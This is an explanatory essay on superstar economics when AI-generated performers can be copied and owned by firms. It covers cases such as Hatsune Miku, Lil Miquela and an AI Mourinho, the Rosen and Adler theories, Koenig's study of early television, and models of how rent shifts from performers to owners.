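# Superstar Economics When Synthetic Performers Can Be Copied and Owned

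## What is a synthetic performer, and what does it mean to own one?

A synthetic performer is a singer, actor, presenter or companion that is not a living person. AI software generates its face, voice or behaviour. Companies use synthetic performers in advertisements, songs, news bulletins and private conversations. Audiences follow a persona, which is a recognisable identity with a name, face, voice and manner. A persona may belong to a living person or to the firm that invented it.

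Entertainment paid its workers very unequally long before synthetic performers existed. A recording costs about as much to make whether a thousand people play it or a hundred million do, and a few stars have taken most of the money. Economists use the term "superstar effect" for the way small differences in talent or popularity turn into very large differences in income. But those stars were people who got tired, could sing in only one city at a time, and had agents who asked for more money once they became famous. A firm that owns its star avoids most of these problems. It is unclear who will then collect the money from stardom, and how many stars will divide it.

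### Four kinds of performer

Press coverage applies the phrase "AI star" to several different arrangements. In the mildest, a human performer uses AI tools, as when a singer has a program draft a backing track and then sings over it herself. She is still a human performer and does her own bargaining. This arrangement is probably the most common. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book on AI in the creative industries, cites a survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries in which 86 per cent used generative AI, though the survey came from Adobe, which sells such tools.

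A licensed digital replica is an AI-generated copy of a real, identifiable person's voice or appearance, made with that person's agreement. For the 2026 football World Cup, Coca-Cola sponsored a series in which a replica of the manager José Mourinho commented on the matches.

Another kind of synthetic performer is a persona that a firm invents and owns outright, with no living original. The company Particle6 presented one such persona, the synthetic actress Tilly Norwood, at a Zurich film festival in September 2025.

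The last kind is the AI companion, a conversational character that a firm sells for friendship, romance or emotional support. An early attempt was Fable Studio's Lucy, a cartoonish character that responded to viewers' reactions in real time. According to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted in 2019, the company promised customers a "two-way emotional relationship" with its creations.

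These categories overlap. Coca-Cola's Chinese campaign for the same World Cup offered an avatar of the former footballer Fan Zhiyi. The press release, AAP's *Coca-Cola's World Cup AI Avatar Showcases Brand's Cutting-edge AI Innovation*, describes live conversation with fans at any hour, so this replica of a real man works much like a companion.

### Owned stars before generative AI

Firms owned invented stars well before software could draw or write for them. Crypton Future Media, a music technology company in Sapporo, released the singing synthesizer Hatsune Miku in August 2007. The user enters a melody and lyrics, and the program sings them in a voice built from recordings of the voice actress Saki Fujita. Wataru Sasaki, who created the character, told Yamana (*What does Hatsune Miku embody?*, 2018) that voice synthesis alone would not have attracted many users. The company therefore gave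 the voice a body and marketed it like an anime character.

That decision seems to have been worth more than the software. The program had sold about 60,000 copies by January 2011, while the Nomura Research Institute put total sales of Miku merchandise at roughly ten billion yen by March 2012. To match that, each copy would have had to cost more than 160,000 yen. (The merchandise figure is for sales, of which a licensor keeps only a part.)

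Crypton Future Media's *Hatsune Miku and Piapro Characters* makes clear that the firm owns the character, but outside users built the character's career by writing the songs and making the videos. In *Who is Hatsune Miku?* the firm counts over 100,000 released songs and a million artworks, and since 2012 it has let anyone reuse the original illustrations for non-commercial purposes. When the character began to give concerts as a projection, they took a sizeable staff to run, and Sasaki came to think of the songwriters as "the real stars".

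Lil Miquela is the opposite case, a persona whose owner kept control of the script. Brud, a Los Angeles start-up, introduced the character on Instagram in 2016 as a 19-year-old of Brazilian and Spanish heritage, and for two years did not admit that it ran the account. Miquela released songs and appeared in campaigns for Prada and Calvin Klein. According to The Drum's *Even better than the real thing?* (2020), computer-graphics artists made the images, an actor supplied the voice and scriptwriters wrote the thoughts the character shared. The apparent hacking of the account in 2018 also followed a storyline written by Brud.

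Some of this labour is physical. *Shudu and Her “Muses”*, Li's study of the virtual model, reports that images of Shudu often begin with a photoshoot of a real woman in the real garment, because few designers have digital versions of their clothes. For Shudu's appearance at the 2019 British film awards, one model stood in for the pictures of her getting ready and another performed her movements in a motion-capture suit.

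Strictly speaking, Miku and Miquela began as forerunners of the synthetic performer, because people did most of what AI now does. They show that a firm can own a star without AI, but both needed many people, whether employees or fans, to do the work.

### What the owner has

The owner of an invented persona decides which jobs it takes, collects the fees and can sell the persona. When a brand pays Miquela $10,000 for a sponsored post, as Plansky notes in *The Age of the Digital Celebrity is Here*, the money goes to the team behind the character, since a fictional person cannot sign a contract. In October 2021 the blockchain company Dapper Labs announced that it had bought Brud, which owned Miquela (Dapper Labs, 2021). Hughes (2023) reports in *Virtual Influencers and the New Wave of Digital Labour Exploitation* that investors had valued Brud at close to $125 million two years earlier, and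 that all 32 of its staff joined the buyer, which evidently wanted the makers as well as the character.

Owning a synthetic performer does not mean owning its audience. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, put Miquela's Instagram following at almost three million in 2023, while *Cuáles son las 10 de creadoras de contenido hechas con IA* (Duran San Juan, 2026) gives 2.2 million. Owning a character also does not settle how far the law will stop others from imitating it.

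Four properties make this kind of asset unusual. The first is that the owner of a synthetic performer can copy its ability to give new performances, whereas a recording copies only one performance.

The performer can therefore work in many places at once. *Footballco and Coca-Cola launch AI Mourinho series for World Cup* describes two AI versions of José Mourinho taking opposite sides of the day's argument. The president of Footballco, which ran the series, told Digiday that a celebrity usually gives a brand an hour or two of shooting time (*Coca-Cola’s AI-powered José Mourinho campaign could signal a shift in celebrity partnerships*). The series was to include more than 200 pieces, in English, Spanish and Portuguese. It still required human work. Setup took several months, and during the tournament people were to watch the matches, write the reactions and clear them with the brand and Mourinho's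 representatives before the AI delivered them.

The owner can also adapt the performer to its audience. Li Xie-Carson, who researches virtual influencers at the University of Queensland, told Communications of the ACM that designers can tailor them to different markets and cultural tastes. Through conversation, the performer can also be adapted to each listener, which a human star can do only by meeting fans one at a time.

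Finally, the performer cannot quit or renegotiate. Hughes argues that this is much of the attraction, because human influencers had become expensive and hard to control, some had begun to organise unions, and brands wanted a replacement they could direct completely. Secrecy agreements made it difficult to research the workers directly, and Hughes relies largely on published literature, so the claim about brands' motives is more an argument than a measurement. It is consistent with the account of one agency, The Clueless, which said that the idea for its virtual influencer Aitana López came from campaigns that had run into trouble because of outside models and influencers.

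A licensed replica has this last property only in part, because the person behind it can refuse the next contract. The staff behind an invented persona can also quit, but they can't take it with them the way a singer takes her voice when she leaves her label. An animator who quit Brud, for example, left Miquela behind.

### Joint consumption, rent and the human share

Joint consumption means that one performance serves many people at almost no extra cost per person, as with a broadcast concert but not a haircut. An AI companion falls somewhere between the two because one character serves every customer, but each reply needs its own computing.

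Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep a performer or an asset in its present use. Suppose a singer earns $2 million a year and would otherwise teach music for $50,000. If she likes the two jobs equally, $1,950,000 of her income is rent, since she would go on singing for anything above a teacher's pay. A famous singer can usually claim a good part of that rent because nobody else can take her place. Suppose an invented persona brings in $5 million a year and costs $3 million in staff, computing and promotion. The remaining $2 million is also rent, but the persona cannot bargain for a share of it.

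The human share is the fraction of spending in a market that reaches human performers as pay, royalties or licence fees. If audiences and advertisers spend $100 million and human performers receive $30 million, the human share is 30 per cent. A fee to Mourinho for the use of his likeness would count, and so would the fee of the actor who voiced Miquela. The wages of Miquela's animators and scriptwriters would not, because they are not performers. The human share can therefore fall sharply while many people still earn a living in production.

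### Measuring concentration

Take a market of ten performers who earn, in thousands of dollars, 600, 300, 200, 150, 120, 100, 86, 75, 67 and 60. Together they earn 1,758.

The simplest measure is the top share. The leading performer has 34 per cent of the income and the leading two have 51 per cent. A top share does not show how the others divide the rest.

The Gini coefficient uses every income. It is 0 when all performers earn the same and approaches 1 as one of them takes everything. To compute it, number the performers from the poorest (1) to the richest (*n*), multiply each income by its number and add up the results. Then

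G = 2 × (that sum) ÷ (*n* × total income) − (*n* + 1) ÷ *n*.

Here the sum is 13,333, so G = 26,666 ÷ 17,580 − 1.1, or about 0.42.

The Pareto exponent, α, describes only the top of the distribution, where the number of performers earning at least *x* is often roughly proportional to *x* to the power −α. A lower α means more inequality among the top earners. In the example, one performer earns at least 600, two earn at least 300 and four earn at least 150. The number doubles each time the threshold halves, so the exponent is 1. If the exponent were 2, the number would quadruple each time, and the ten incomes would decline much more gradually from highest to lowest.

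| Ten incomes (thousands of dollars) | Pareto exponent | Top performer's share | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 300, 200, 150, 120, 100, 86, 75, 67, 60 | 1 | 34% | 0.42 |
| 600, 424, 346, 300, 268, 245, 227, 212, 200, 190 | 2 | 20% | 0.20 |

The measures can disagree when cheap synthetic performers enter a market. If ninety newcomers who earn nothing join the first market, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.42 to 0.94, although no established performer has gained or lost a dollar. The leading performer's share is still 34 per cent and the exponent at the top is still 1, but the share of the "top 10 per cent" rises from 34 per cent to 100, because that group now includes all ten original performers. A rising Gini in a market full of new uploads is thus weak evidence that the stars are increasing their lead over other established performers.

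Persona-level concentration is the share held by the most popular individual performers, and owner-level concentration is the share held by the firms that own the most performers. If one firm owned the performers ranked second to sixth in the first market, it would collect 870 of the 1,758, or 49 per cent, without owning the biggest star, and every figure in the table would stay the same.

### The limit on attention

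Software can multiply performers, but the hours in a day are fixed. If a million listeners each have two free hours in the evening, they have two million hours in total. Split among ten performers, that averages 200,000 hours each; split among ten thousand, it averages 200. Synthetic performers may increase total listening time somewhat, for instance by filling a commute that used to pass in silence, but past some point an hour with one performer is taken from another performer or from something else.

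Every songwriter who bought the Miku software had the same singer, so none could stand out by having a better voice. Even so, Sasaki told Yamana that, judging by play counts, very few creators kept producing hits, and many uploaded less as their plays declined. This is one developer's impression of a single community, given without figures, but it suggests that giving every songwriter the same star is not enough to spread the audience among them.

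## Why do a few performers earn most of the money?

The standard answer still comes from *The Economics of Superstars*, a 1981 paper by the economist Sherwin Rosen. Rosen argued that stars are better than their rivals, though perhaps only slightly, and that the way people consume entertainment turns this difference into a larger gap in income. Moshe Adler, another economist, replied in 1985 that stars may be no better than many unknown performers. Income figures alone cannot settle the dispute, since a few performers would be rich and most poor under either account.

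### Rosen: small differences, large audiences

Rosen's argument starts from imperfect substitution. A listener cannot replace a fine singer with two dull ones in the way a farmer can replace one fast fruit picker with two slow ones. Felix Koenig, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the same point about comedians in the American Economic Association's *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), and adds that superstar incomes do not arise where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good one. Autor (2026) calls this feature of work "indivisibilities" in the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*, because nobody can merge several entertainers into one "super-worker". One person therefore has to do each job, and pay need not be proportional to skill.

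Imperfect substitution explains why people will pay more for the better singer, but not why she earns fifty times as much. Rosen explained the size of the gap with joint consumption, which lets the better singer serve the next-best singer's customers as well as her own.

In a simplified version of the model, income rises faster than talent. A singer of talent *t* charges each listener *t* dollars. Each extra listener costs more to reach than the one before, because halls get bigger and the people at the back hear less. The *m*-th listener costs *m*^*e* dollars to reach, where *e* measures how fast that cost rises. The singer adds listeners until the next one would cost more than the ticket price, so she stops at *m*^*e* = *t*. Her audience is therefore *t*^(1/*e*), and her income after costs is proportional to *t*^(1 + 1/*e*).

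| *e* | Extra audience of a singer who is 10 per cent better | Extra income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 46% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 159% | 185% |

The singers' talents are the same in every row, and only the cost of reaching a large audience differs. A scale-related technical change lowers this cost, so one performer can serve more people. Rosen's main prediction was that such changes would concentrate income at the top.

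In this sketch the price depends only on the singer's own talent, but in practice her rivals can cut their prices. In *Stardom and Talent*, a later restatement of his theory, Adler (2005) recounts an example by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot. Two consumers would each pay up to $1 for artist A and up to $2 for the better artist B. If each artist can serve only one customer, A earns $1 and B earns $2. If both can make copies at no cost and B charges more than $1, A can take both customers by dropping his price to almost nothing. So B charges each customer $1 and still earns $2, while A earns nothing.

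How much B gains depends on the size of her lead. Copying would have raised her income from $3 to $4 if the consumers had valued her at $3, but cut it to $1 if they had valued her at $1.50. Adler makes a similar point about Rosen's model. An artist far ahead of the rest is a monopolist, and will usually earn more by charging a high price to some people than a low price to everyone. If several artists tie for first place, one of them may serve the entire market, but because the others could replace her, she can charge only enough to cover her costs and the wage she could earn elsewhere. A star can therefore be both enormously popular and enormously rich only if her lead is neither too large nor too small. *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri, 2012) likewise argues that small differences in quality may not produce large differences in earnings, and that superstar incomes also occur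 in markets that lack the features Rosen relied on.

### Adler: knowing what other people know

Adler thinks many artists have enough talent to be stars, but few become stars because the enjoyment of art depends on knowledge, which he calls consumption capital. People enjoy a singer more when they know her songs, her history and the arguments about which album was best. They build up this knowledge by listening, talking with friends and reading about her. Talking and reading are much easier when the singer is popular, since a fan of an obscure singer has trouble finding anyone to talk to and has little to read. Consumers therefore have a reason to choose the artist other people have chosen, even if she sings no better than the rest.

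A star can then emerge by accident. Suppose a thousand people each pick one of ten equally good singers at random. The average singer gets a hundred listeners, but the luckiest will typically get about 115. A newcomer who asks around is slightly more likely to meet one of her fans, and so to become one. Each new fan increases the chance that the next newcomer will choose her too. Some artists try to create this early lead themselves. Adler mentions authors who buy their own books to get them onto the bestseller list, and musicians who pay disc jockeys to play their records.

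Fans will still believe that the winner deserved to win, because they compare a singer whose work they know well with one they have just heard for the first time, and the familiar singer gives more pleasure. A fair comparison would require them to know both equally well. Adler argues that success therefore makes some performers seem more talented than others, and this apparent talent then seems to justify their success.

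Rosen and Adler disagree most clearly about whether a cheaper rival would take a star's audience. In Rosen's model, an equally talented singer would do so by charging slightly less, but in Adler's she would not, because a discount does not give her listeners anyone to talk to about her. Adler thinks Borghans and Groot's example needs this explanation. They suggested that audiences stay with B, the more talented performer, because they like to watch the performer known to be the best, but A's lower price already compensates them for his lesser talent. Their loyalty makes sense if they value B's popularity.

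Borghans and Groot objected that if many performers could become the star, each would spend money on promotion to improve her chances, and this would use up the star's income. Adler replied that all the contenders share the spending, while one winner gets the whole prize. If a hundred equal singers compete for $1 million, each has one chance in a hundred and will spend at most $10,000, so the winner keeps at least $990,000. Adler's reply holds for the winner, but by the same arithmetic the singers as a group could spend the whole million.

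A model by Glenn MacDonald (1988), described in Adler's review, falls between these two positions. It explains how people find out who is talented, which Rosen's model does not. Every performer sometimes gives a good show and sometimes a bad one, but the talented give good ones more often. Performers who start badly tend to drop out, so audiences will pay more for someone with a good record. In this model, luck matters at the start of a career, but performers of equal talent end up doing equally well.

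### Tests of talent and luck

The obvious test is to compare talent with income. Adler describes an attempt by William Hamlen, who measured the harmonic quality of singers' voices. Better voices sold more records, but sales differed less than voices did, whereas Rosen's theory requires them to differ more. Günther Schulze reasonably objected that harmonic quality may not be what makes a good rock or folk singer. Kee Chung and Raymond Cox found that success among artists fits a snowballing process, in which each sale of a record makes the next one more likely, and they counted this in Adler's favour. But Schulze pointed out that sales could also snowball because people kept choosing the better record, so the finding does not show which theory is right.

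Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours studied the Queen Elizabeth piano competition and found that the order in which the pianists play affects their results, although the organisers assign it at random. Pianists who do well go on to have more successful careers, so some of that success comes from the random draw. It is less clear why audiences follow the result. Adler suggests that they learn from the prize which pianist other people will be listening to, but they may simply take it as evidence of talent.

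Running the same market several times would show whether the same performers win each time. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this with an online music site called Music Lab. They picked 48 songs by 48 little-known bands, excluding bands that toured widely or had many visitors to their web pages. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people visited the site, most of them from a website popular with American teenagers. Visitors could listen to any of the songs, had to rate the ones they played, and could then download them for free.

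The software assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where visitors could also see how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world, so the worlds started out the same and developed separately. The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first experiment, the site displayed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, it displayed them in a single column, with the most downloaded song first in the eight worlds.

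Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. This share reflects what these visitors liked when left alone rather than musical merit, but it is the right measure for the purpose. In both experiments, all eight worlds had a higher Gini coefficient than the independent group, so seeing other people's choices made the outcome more unequal. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. The average gap in a song's market share between two worlds was larger than the gap between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others.

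These results count against a strict reading of Rosen, in which everyone knows how good the performers are and the best one wins. The songs were identical in all eight worlds, so differences in quality cannot explain why the winners changed. Salganik and colleagues call Rosen's explanation "incomplete", which seems fair, because quality still mattered. The results count equally against the idea that stardom is pure luck.

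The experiments support Adler's conclusion more than his reasoning. Visitors could take part only once and had no way to discuss the songs on the site, and the median visitor played one song and downloaded none, so nobody had time to accumulate consumption capital. People more likely treated the download counts as a hint about which songs were worth hearing. In the second experiment, the popular songs were also at the top of the page, where people may have clicked on them without caring about popularity. The first experiment avoids this problem because the songs' positions were random.

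In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, 12,207 participants used a similar site on which the researchers showed the songs' popularity rankings in reverse. For most songs, though not all, the false popularity became real over time.

Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which also have advertising, critics and conversation. But the songs in the experiment were free and nobody earned anything, so although it can show how visible popularity changes who wins, it can't show how a new technology changes what the winners are paid.

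### Matching talent to theatres

In *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, Koenig (2023) used the arrival of television in the United States as a natural experiment. He had no measure of talent, so he asked how the distribution of income should change when technology changes and talent does not.

In the model, theatres differ in size, *s*, and entertainers differ in talent, *t*. Each theatre hires one entertainer and earns

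*Y* = π × (*s* × *t*)^(1/φ),

where π is the price of entertainment. The scale parameter φ (phi) describes how hard it is to produce on a large scale. A scale-related technical change lowers φ, which raises the takings of a large theatre with a good performer far more than those of a small theatre with a poor one.

Talent is worth more in a bigger theatre. In an example where π and φ are 1, two theatres have 1,000 and 100 seats, and two actors have talents of 2 and 1. Hiring the better actor instead of the other adds 1,000 to the large theatre's takings but only 100 to the small one's, so the large theatre will outbid the small one for her. With many theatres and actors, the best actor ends up in the largest theatre, the second best in the second largest, and so on. The pay gap between each actor and the next one down equals the amount her extra talent adds to her theatre's takings. If she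 asked for more, her theatre would hire the next actor down, and if it offered less, a slightly smaller theatre would hire her away.

Koenig assumes that theatre sizes and talents both follow Pareto distributions. An entertainer who is just inside the top fraction *p* of the profession has talent *p*^(−*b*) and works in a theatre of size *p*^(−*a*), where a larger *a* or *b* means that sizes or talents are more unequal. (Koenig uses Greek letters for these.) Adding up the steps in pay from the bottom of the profession gives

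wage = π × *b*/(*a* + *b*) × *p*^(−(*a* + *b*)/φ).

The entertainer receives a fraction *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the takings, and the theatre keeps the rest. The Pareto exponent of entertainers' incomes is φ/(*a* + *b*), so a fall in φ makes top incomes more unequal even if nobody becomes more talented.

Suppose that *a* + *b* is 0.5 and that a new technology cuts φ from 1 to 0.5. The Pareto exponent then falls from 2 to 1. Suppose also that π halves, because the stars now supply much more entertainment and this pushes down its price. An entertainer at the top 1 per cent mark then earns five times as much as before, and one at the top 4 per cent mark earns two and a half times as much. At the top 25 per cent mark, pay does not change. The median entertainer earns 29 per cent less, and the weakest earn half as much as before.

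Koenig derives four predictions about what a scale-related technical change will do:

1. The share of entertainers with extremely high incomes rises.
2. This rise is larger at higher incomes, so the very top pulls away from the merely well paid.
3. The number of mid-paid jobs falls.
4. Total employment falls, because some entertainers can now earn more in another line of work.

The first two predictions follow from the fall in φ. The third also needs demand to be fairly inelastic, so that the extra supply lowers the price instead of attracting new customers. The fourth could fail in a city that sold enough entertainment to its neighbours, which would then lose the jobs instead. These predictions differ from those of the usual theory of technology and inequality, in which new machines raise the demand for skilled workers as a group. That theory does not easily explain why the best-paid 1 per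 cent gain more than the next 4 per cent, or why anyone loses a job.

### What television did to entertainers' pay

Before television, successful entertainers typically played to live audiences of a few hundred. By 1949 a local station could reach tens of thousands. Early stations had to film live and close to their antennas, and programmes relayed from elsewhere had poor pictures, so almost only local entertainers gained a larger audience when a station launched. One was Korla Pandit, a Los Angeles organist who wore a jewelled turban and pretended to be Indian. His show ran several days a week on the station KTLA, and he won a local television magazine's poll for the personality who most deserved national recognition.

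The government decided where stations would open, largely based on fixed characteristics such as population. This matters because companies might have chosen places where entertainers' incomes were already rising. In 1948 the regulator discovered that an error in its model of how signals spread had caused neighbouring stations to interfere with one another. It stopped issuing licences for four years, which left the places next in line without stations. In 1956 the videotape recorder arrived, and production moved from local stations to national centres.

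Koenig compared 722 local labour markets using the censuses from 1940 to 1970. He measured how the incomes of actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers changed in places that gained a television station, relative to places that did not. His main measure was the share of entertainers who earned enough to be in the top 1 per cent of American workers, which in 1950 took a little over $8,000 a year.

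One local station roughly doubled that share, raising it by about 4 percentage points from about 4 percent. Each station added about 31 such entertainers. Koenig calculated the share using a fixed number of entertainers, so that it could not rise just because poorly paid ones left. The number of entertainers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of American wages grew by about half, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The number fell at every level between the 25th and 90th percentiles and grew at the bottom. This pattern is close to the one the model predicts.

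The gains also increased towards the top of the profession. A station raised the income share of the best-paid 10 per cent of local entertainers by about 26 per cent, that of the top 1 per cent by 57 per cent and that of the top 0.1 per cent by about 97 per cent. These figures are less certain than the counts, because the census did not record the highest wages exactly and Koenig estimated them by assuming a Pareto distribution.

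To measure the effect on jobs, he compared places by whether they could receive a television signal, because even people without a local station could watch television instead of going to local shows. The arrival of a signal reduced entertainers' employment by about 13 per cent, with a margin of error running from about 1 per cent to more than 20. Migration explains little of the change in top incomes. Few entertainers moved, and even the largest plausible amount of movement would account for only a quarter of the effect.

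The best evidence that television caused these changes is that they ended when local filming did. By 1970, places that had once had stations no longer had an unusual share of very highly paid entertainers. Pandit failed to become a national star, and by the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at shopping mall openings. Top incomes never rose in places where the licence freeze had blocked a station. They also did not rise for doctors, engineers and managers in places that got one, so a general local boom is an unlikely explanation.

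This is strong evidence that a larger market raises the pay of the stars at the expense of the middle, as Rosen predicted. It does not show that the stars were more talented, because Adler's theory predicts much the same result. People who can all watch the same organist can also all talk about him, and they have less reason to follow one who plays only at the local theatre. The end of the local effects after videotape also fits both theories, because national stars may have been better than local ones and were certainly known to more people.

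Koenig's one piece of evidence on who the stars had been comes from a 1949 directory of about a hundred leading television entertainers, 59 of whom he found in the 1940 census. About 60 per cent of those 59 had already been in the top tenth of American wages, allowing for age, education and sex, and fewer than 5 per cent had been in the bottom tenth. Stations openly hired from vaudeville and other established shows, so television's stars were not picked at random from unknown performers. But a vaudeville star came with fans as well as talent, and the 1940 wages don't show whether stations were paying for the fans or the talent. Of the evidence here, only the Music Lab experiments and the piano competition vary a performer's luck while holding talent fixed. They show that luck affects who wins, but not whether fans follow the winner for Adler's reason.

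Koenig also tested whether competition between employers affected top incomes. They hardly grew in towns with only one station, while the share of entertainers in the top 1 per cent rose by about 9 percentage points more in towns where two or more stations competed. Places where the freeze had kept out a second station looked like the other one-station towns. The estimates are imprecise because relatively few places had stations, but they agree with the matching model, in which a performer's pay rises with her audience because another theatre would hire her. A lone station also gave its performers a much larger audience, but no other station in town could hire them.

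## What changes in the theory when the star can be copied and owned?

The theatres in Koenig's model bid for performers, but nobody can hire a synthetic performer away from its owner. The owner also doesn't have to choose between theatres, because it can send a copy to each. Rosen and Adler both assumed that a star is one person selling her own work. A synthetic star has unlimited time, and its owner collects the pay. Near-copies of the star also become cheap, and each listener can hear a different performance. These changes push incomes in different directions.

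### No limit on the star's time

Recording and broadcasting removed part of this limit long ago. One song can reach everybody, but the singer still has to make the next song and show up for each concert and advertisement. Much of the work she has no time for goes to less famous performers.

In the earlier example, two theatres have 1,000 and 100 seats, and two actors have talents of 2 and 1. With the better actor in the large theatre, the takings are 2,000 and 100. If the better performer is synthetic and copies cost nothing, both theatres use it, and total takings rise from 2,100 to 2,200, about 5 per cent. The weaker actor loses her only job. Even if she offered to work for nothing, the synthetic performer's owner could charge the large theatre up to 1,000 and the small one up to 100, since each would lose that much by hiring her instead.

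In this example, the audience gains little and the second-best performer loses her whole income, which she earned only because the star could not be in two places at once. The example assumes that audiences want the best performer every night. If they like variety, the second-best performer keeps some work, though the star's owner may be able to supply the variety too.

Digitopoly's *Can Digital Technologies Replace Superstars?* (2011) raised the possibility early, after the Japanese pop star Aimi Eguchi turned out to be a digital creation. The post observed that technology had made rock stars richer by letting them reach more people, but that nothing guaranteed it would replace only low-paid work.

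### The rent moves to the owner

A general rule about who collects rent comes from Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques (2021), in *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks*. They divide the economy's inputs into ordinary labour, ordinary capital and a "bottleneck" that digital technology cannot duplicate. As technology makes the first two more plentiful, their price falls and the bottleneck takes a larger share of income. The main bottleneck they have in mind is the work of superstars. By their estimate, about 3 per cent of American workers have belonged to a superstar economy since 1980, and the group's share of national income almost doubled by 2016. (This covers every occupation, and entertainers are a small part of it.)

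Benzell and colleagues add that a firm may own what such workers produce and accumulate it as an intangible asset. A successful persona fits this description well. But if any firm can generate an equally good singer, good singing is no longer a bottleneck and earns its owner no rent. The scarce asset may then be a name that the law protects, a place on a popular platform or an audience's habit of listening. Benzell and colleagues give the example of a social network. Many networks may have been equally good at the start, but everybody joined the same one, and its owner collects the rent. Adler gives much the same account of singers.

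The bottleneck could also be the people who invent personas. If only a few designers can do it reliably, firms will bid for them as theatres once bid for actors, and the designers will become the stars, though their pay would not count towards the human share.

Korinek and Ng (2017), in *The Macroeconomics of Superstars*, calculate how much an owner can earn. In their model, ordinary firms compete and therefore charge no more than their costs. One entrepreneur then automates a fraction γ (gamma) of the tasks with software. The software has a fixed cost, but using it for one more customer costs nothing, so each additional unit costs her 1 − γ times what it costs the other firms. Nobody else may use the invention, so she can charge more than her costs. How much more depends on ε (epsilon), which measures how strongly customers respond to price. When ε is 2, a price rise of 1 per cent reduces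 sales by about 2 per cent.

If the saving is small, she would like to charge more than the ordinary firms do, but she would lose her customers to them, so she matches their price and keeps the whole saving. If the saving is large, she earns more by undercutting them. Her profit before the fixed cost, as a share of revenue, is therefore the smaller of γ and 1/ε.

Suppose an industry sells 100 performances at $10 each, and ε is 2:

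| Fraction of tasks automated | Cost per performance | Price | Performances sold | Owner's profit before fixed cost | Paid to labour and ordinary capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $10 | 100 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.3 | $7 | $10 | 100 | $300 | $700 |
| 0.5 | $5 | $10 | 100 | $500 | $500 |
| 0.8 | $2 | $4 | 625 | $1,250 | $1,250 |

Until the software does half the tasks, every dollar the owner gains comes from someone else's pay, and audiences don't benefit. After that, the price falls and sales grow so much that workers and ordinary investors together receive more than they did at the start, although their share of revenue stays at half. Korinek and Ng find the same two stages when every industry automates at once. At first, wages stay flat while the owners receive all the growth, and later wages grow along with output.

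The good outcome in the last row requires people to consume more than six times as many performances. One kind of entertainment might grow that much by drawing people away from the others, but entertainment as a whole could not, because the hours in a day are fixed. Korinek and Ng also consider an ε of 1 or less, where lower prices attract too few extra customers to be worth offering. The owner then never passes on savings, and her share of revenue keeps rising with γ until she has nearly all of it. An industry whose customers have little free time left may well be closer to this case.

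Even in the last row of the table, the $1,250 may not go to performers. If software does the singing and the remaining tasks are engineering and promotion, human performers receive none of it.

Competition between owners lowers the profit share. When Korinek and Ng add a second firm with an equally good invention, the share halves, from 1/ε to 1/(2ε). In the example with γ at 0.8, the price falls from $4 to $2.67 and profit falls from 50 to 25 per cent of revenue. Extending the same formula to ten equal firms gives a profit share of 5 per cent. But if one firm owned all ten synthetic performers, it would have no reason to let them compete on price, and the profit share would stay at 50 per cent.

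Korinek and Ng's preferred remedy is for governments to pay the fixed cost of useful innovations and let everyone use them, which would eliminate the owner's rent. They admit that this would require a lot of tax revenue, and that researchers might not do the work without the prospect of superstar incomes. Another of their remedies is to charge a fixed fee for access, much like a subscription, and supply each extra unit at cost. This removes the artificial scarcity but can leave the owner with a large profit.

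### Cheap near-copies

A human star is hard to imitate because an imitator needs a similar voice, years of practice and some luck. A rival or the owner of a synthetic star may be able to produce something almost as good as that star in much less time.

Suppose three performers have qualities of 1.10, 1.05 and 1.00, and each one's share of the audience is proportional to quality to the power 20, an exponent invented to make the superstar effect easy to see. The leader is 10 per cent better than the third performer but attracts about 6.7 times as many people (1.10²⁰ ≈ 6.7). *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (Zhang, 2024), a theoretical model of platforms that carry both human and AI work, uses a rule of the same form.

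Ten imitators of the leader then enter, each with a quality of 1.08.

| | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Leader (1.10) | 65% | 12% |
| Second performer (1.05) | 26% | 5% |
| Third performer (1.00) | 10% | 2% |
| Ten imitators (1.08), together | – | 82% |
| A firm owning the leader and all ten imitators | 65% | 94% |

(The shares do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Each imitator gets about 8 per cent. The most popular persona's share of the audience has fallen from 65 per cent to 12, so persona-level concentration is much lower. Owner-level concentration depends on who made the imitators. The largest owner has 12 per cent of the audience if ten separate firms made them, but 94 per cent if the leader's owner made them all. Even in that second case, a chart of the most popular performers would show many different names.

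A newcomer has more to gain from launching the imitators than the leader's owner does. Launching all ten would gain a newcomer 82 percentage points but the leader's owner only 29, because most of the imitators' audience would come from the owner's own star. A firm with a hit is therefore slower to imitate it than its rivals are, unless it expects them to imitate it anyway or can stop them. How far the law lets an owner stop rivals may affect the result more than anything in the table.

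The example probably exaggerates how evenly the imitators hurt everyone else, because it treats them as ten unrelated attractions. In practice, ten imitations of one singer would mostly divide that singer's fans. The imitators do not have to be nearly as good as the leader to do damage, since ten new performers no better than the third performer would still cut the leader's share from 65 to 33 per cent.

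Some near-copies may help the original. *AI did it my way*, an article in The Economist, reports that streams of Eminem's songs rose by about a fifth after the DJ David Guetta posted a clip with an AI imitation of Eminem's rapping. The calculation is by Will Page, a former chief economist of Spotify. This is a single case involving a very famous rapper, and the clip pointed listeners to a catalogue they already knew.

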